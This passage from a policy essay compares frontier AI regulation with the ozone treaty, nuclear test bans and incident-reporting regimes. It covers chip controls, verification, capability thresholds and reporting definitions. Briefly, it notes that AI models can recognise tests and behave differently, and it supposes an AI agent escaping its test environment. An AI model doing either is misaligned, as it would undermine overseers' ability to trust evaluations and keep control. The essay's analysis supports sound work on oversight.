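A few companies develop frontier AI and make advanced chips, much as five companies dominated CFC production. Some works in Hatz's review propose controlling chips as governments control uranium, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, who also propose this, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that a trained model is a file that others can copy. Controls on chips would therefore limit who trains a model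 more than who uses it afterwards, so the most important duties should apply before a developer releases a model for download.

DuPont is the most useful precedent for companies that request some rules and oppose others. It accepted international limits on CFCs only when it expected American rules that would not apply to its foreign competitors. Similarly, an AI developer may support one national law because it expects several different state laws otherwise. A company's support shows that it finds a rule acceptable, but regulators need other evidence that the rule is strict enough.

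### Rivalry and verification

The test ban is the closest parallel to competition between the United States and China over AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it after the Cuban crisis frightened both governments, and when each had another way to test weapons. Hatz reports a similar explanation from Boudreaux, that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb. The American and Chinese governments do not yet share such an understanding of AI.

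Cooperation on safety might come earlier. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety, also in Hatz's review, found that sharing more complex safety technology requires more trust, because each side may have to reveal sensitive information. Exchanging reports of AI incidents therefore seems a more realistic start than jointly designing safeguards. However, in a model by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety can increase the overall risk from a race because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

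Verifying an AI treaty would resemble verifying a ban on underground nuclear tests. An inspector outside a data centre cannot easily tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing, just as seismologists in 1958 could not reliably tell an explosion from an earthquake. In one of the reviewed studies, Baker argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Like the test ban, the first AI treaty would probably cover what countries can detect, such as very large training runs, and leave out smaller models that might be dangerous.

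### The speed of AI and of law

None of the earlier technologies changed as fast as frontier AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, which means it doubled about every five and a half months. The ozone treaty requires an expert assessment at least every four years. In four years of growth at this pace, the computing used to train a leading model would increase about 400-fold.

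Genetic engineering is again the closest case, because NIH was able to relax its guidelines within three years without a new statute. The European Commission can similarly change the AI Act's computing threshold by delegated act, without a full parliamentary vote. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. But fast revision makes it harder for companies to plan and gives elected politicians less control over the rule.

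### A threshold that triggers a duty

Suppose a law requires outside review and extra safeguards before a company releases a model that makes serious cyberattacks much easier. Such a law would let people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree in advance on what to do if it does. Bommasani and colleagues quote a definition that Google already uses for one of its own warning levels, under which a model helps so much with high-impact attacks that it reduces their cost by a factor of ten or more. As a legal test, this would be

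R = (cost of an attack without the model) / (cost with the model)

and the duty would apply when R is at least 10. The ozone treaty's limit on each country's consumption has a comparable form:

Σ wᵢ × (production + imports − exports)ᵢ ≤ k × (weighted total in 1986)

Here i stands for each chemical in a controlled group, w is the damage it does to ozone per tonne, and k is the fraction of 1986 consumption that the treaty allows. The original treaty would have lowered k for CFCs to 0.5 by 1998. After later assessments, governments lowered it to zero. The two rules need different measurements:

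| | Ozone limit | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone | Cost of an attack with and without the model |
| Baseline | Consumption in 1986 | What attackers can do with other tools, which keeps changing |
| Source of the figures | Factory and customs records | Tests that developers mostly run themselves |
| Outside check | Concentrations of the gases in the air | Repeated tests by independent researchers |
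| Revision | A smaller fraction or an earlier date | A new ratio, a new test or a new baseline |

Imagine that skilled testers need 400 hours to break into a practice network without a model and 50 hours with it. The measured R is then 8, which is below 10, so no duty applies. But the testers and the network were only a sample, and the true value might be from 5 to 13. The result then depends on the burden of proof. The company can release the model without safeguards if the regulator must show that R is at least 10, but not if the company must show that R is below 10. Anthropic effectively accepted the burden of proof when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

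Measuring how much a model helps beginners is harder still. Suppose 10 per cent of beginners complete a laboratory task using ordinary internet searches, and 20 per cent complete it with a model. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the model raised the success rate to 40 per cent, they would need about 30 in each group. A regulator could therefore detect a large effect with a fairly small trial, but detecting a small effect might take so long that the developer would already have replaced the model.

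Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to use the amount of computing as the main trigger, because a developer can calculate it before training starts and because tests cannot find dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use tests to adjust the computing threshold, which is the closest equivalent to adjusting the ozone limits. If the first model to reach a certain test score took 10²⁵ calculations to train and a later one reached it with 2 × 10²⁴, regulators could lower the threshold to 2 × 10²⁴.

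The appropriate trigger also depends on the duty. Casper and colleagues defend crude computing thresholds for process rules, because a mistake only creates unnecessary paperwork for a company. A mistake is more serious when the duty delays a release. A law could therefore use a computing threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need extra safeguards.

Even a good AI threshold would need more revision than the ozone limits did, because AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, while a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whether or not anyone is measuring it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that officials be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as change the threshold's value.

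### Incidents as warning shots

People who work on AI risk often hope for a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to produce regulation but too small to be a catastrophe. The bombing of Hiroshima was a far greater shock than any AI incident so far, yet it did not produce a treaty on nuclear weapons for many years. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951, an idea that would normally have seemed extreme. None of the proposals succeeded, and a shock alone was not enough, as with the leaded petrol deaths of 1924.

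Little research has tested these lessons directly on AI. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that nobody had previously tested proposed criteria for escalating AI incidents against real incidents. Predictions about how governments would react to an AI warning shot therefore rest mostly on evidence from other technologies. The United States has so far responded to the 2026 incidents with a voluntary accord and draft bills, which fits the earlier cases in which no law was ready to pass.

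Officials also have to learn that an incident has happened, which depends partly on how the law defines one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the definitions in use. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", which involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that escaped its test environment but did no serious damage might not meet this definition.

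According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), NIH defines an incident broadly enough to include any escape of an organism from containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. American aviation authorities also require reports of some malfunctions that hurt no one. EU rules for computer failures in finance group related incidents with the same cause, so several small failures can count as one large one. Grouping incidents this way would suit AI, because thousands of organisations may use the same model and encounter the same fault.

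Bommasani and colleagues warn that a broad definition can produce so many reports that the important ones are missed, so they would start with a narrow set of harms and expand it after regular reviews. They also cite an estimate that the American system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Studies of vaccine safety reporting have found that even mandatory systems can miss many reactions. In aviation, people can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. This encourages them to come forward. AI developers may need a similar arrangement, because a company that reports a near miss today gives regulators, competitors and opposing lawyers evidence against it.
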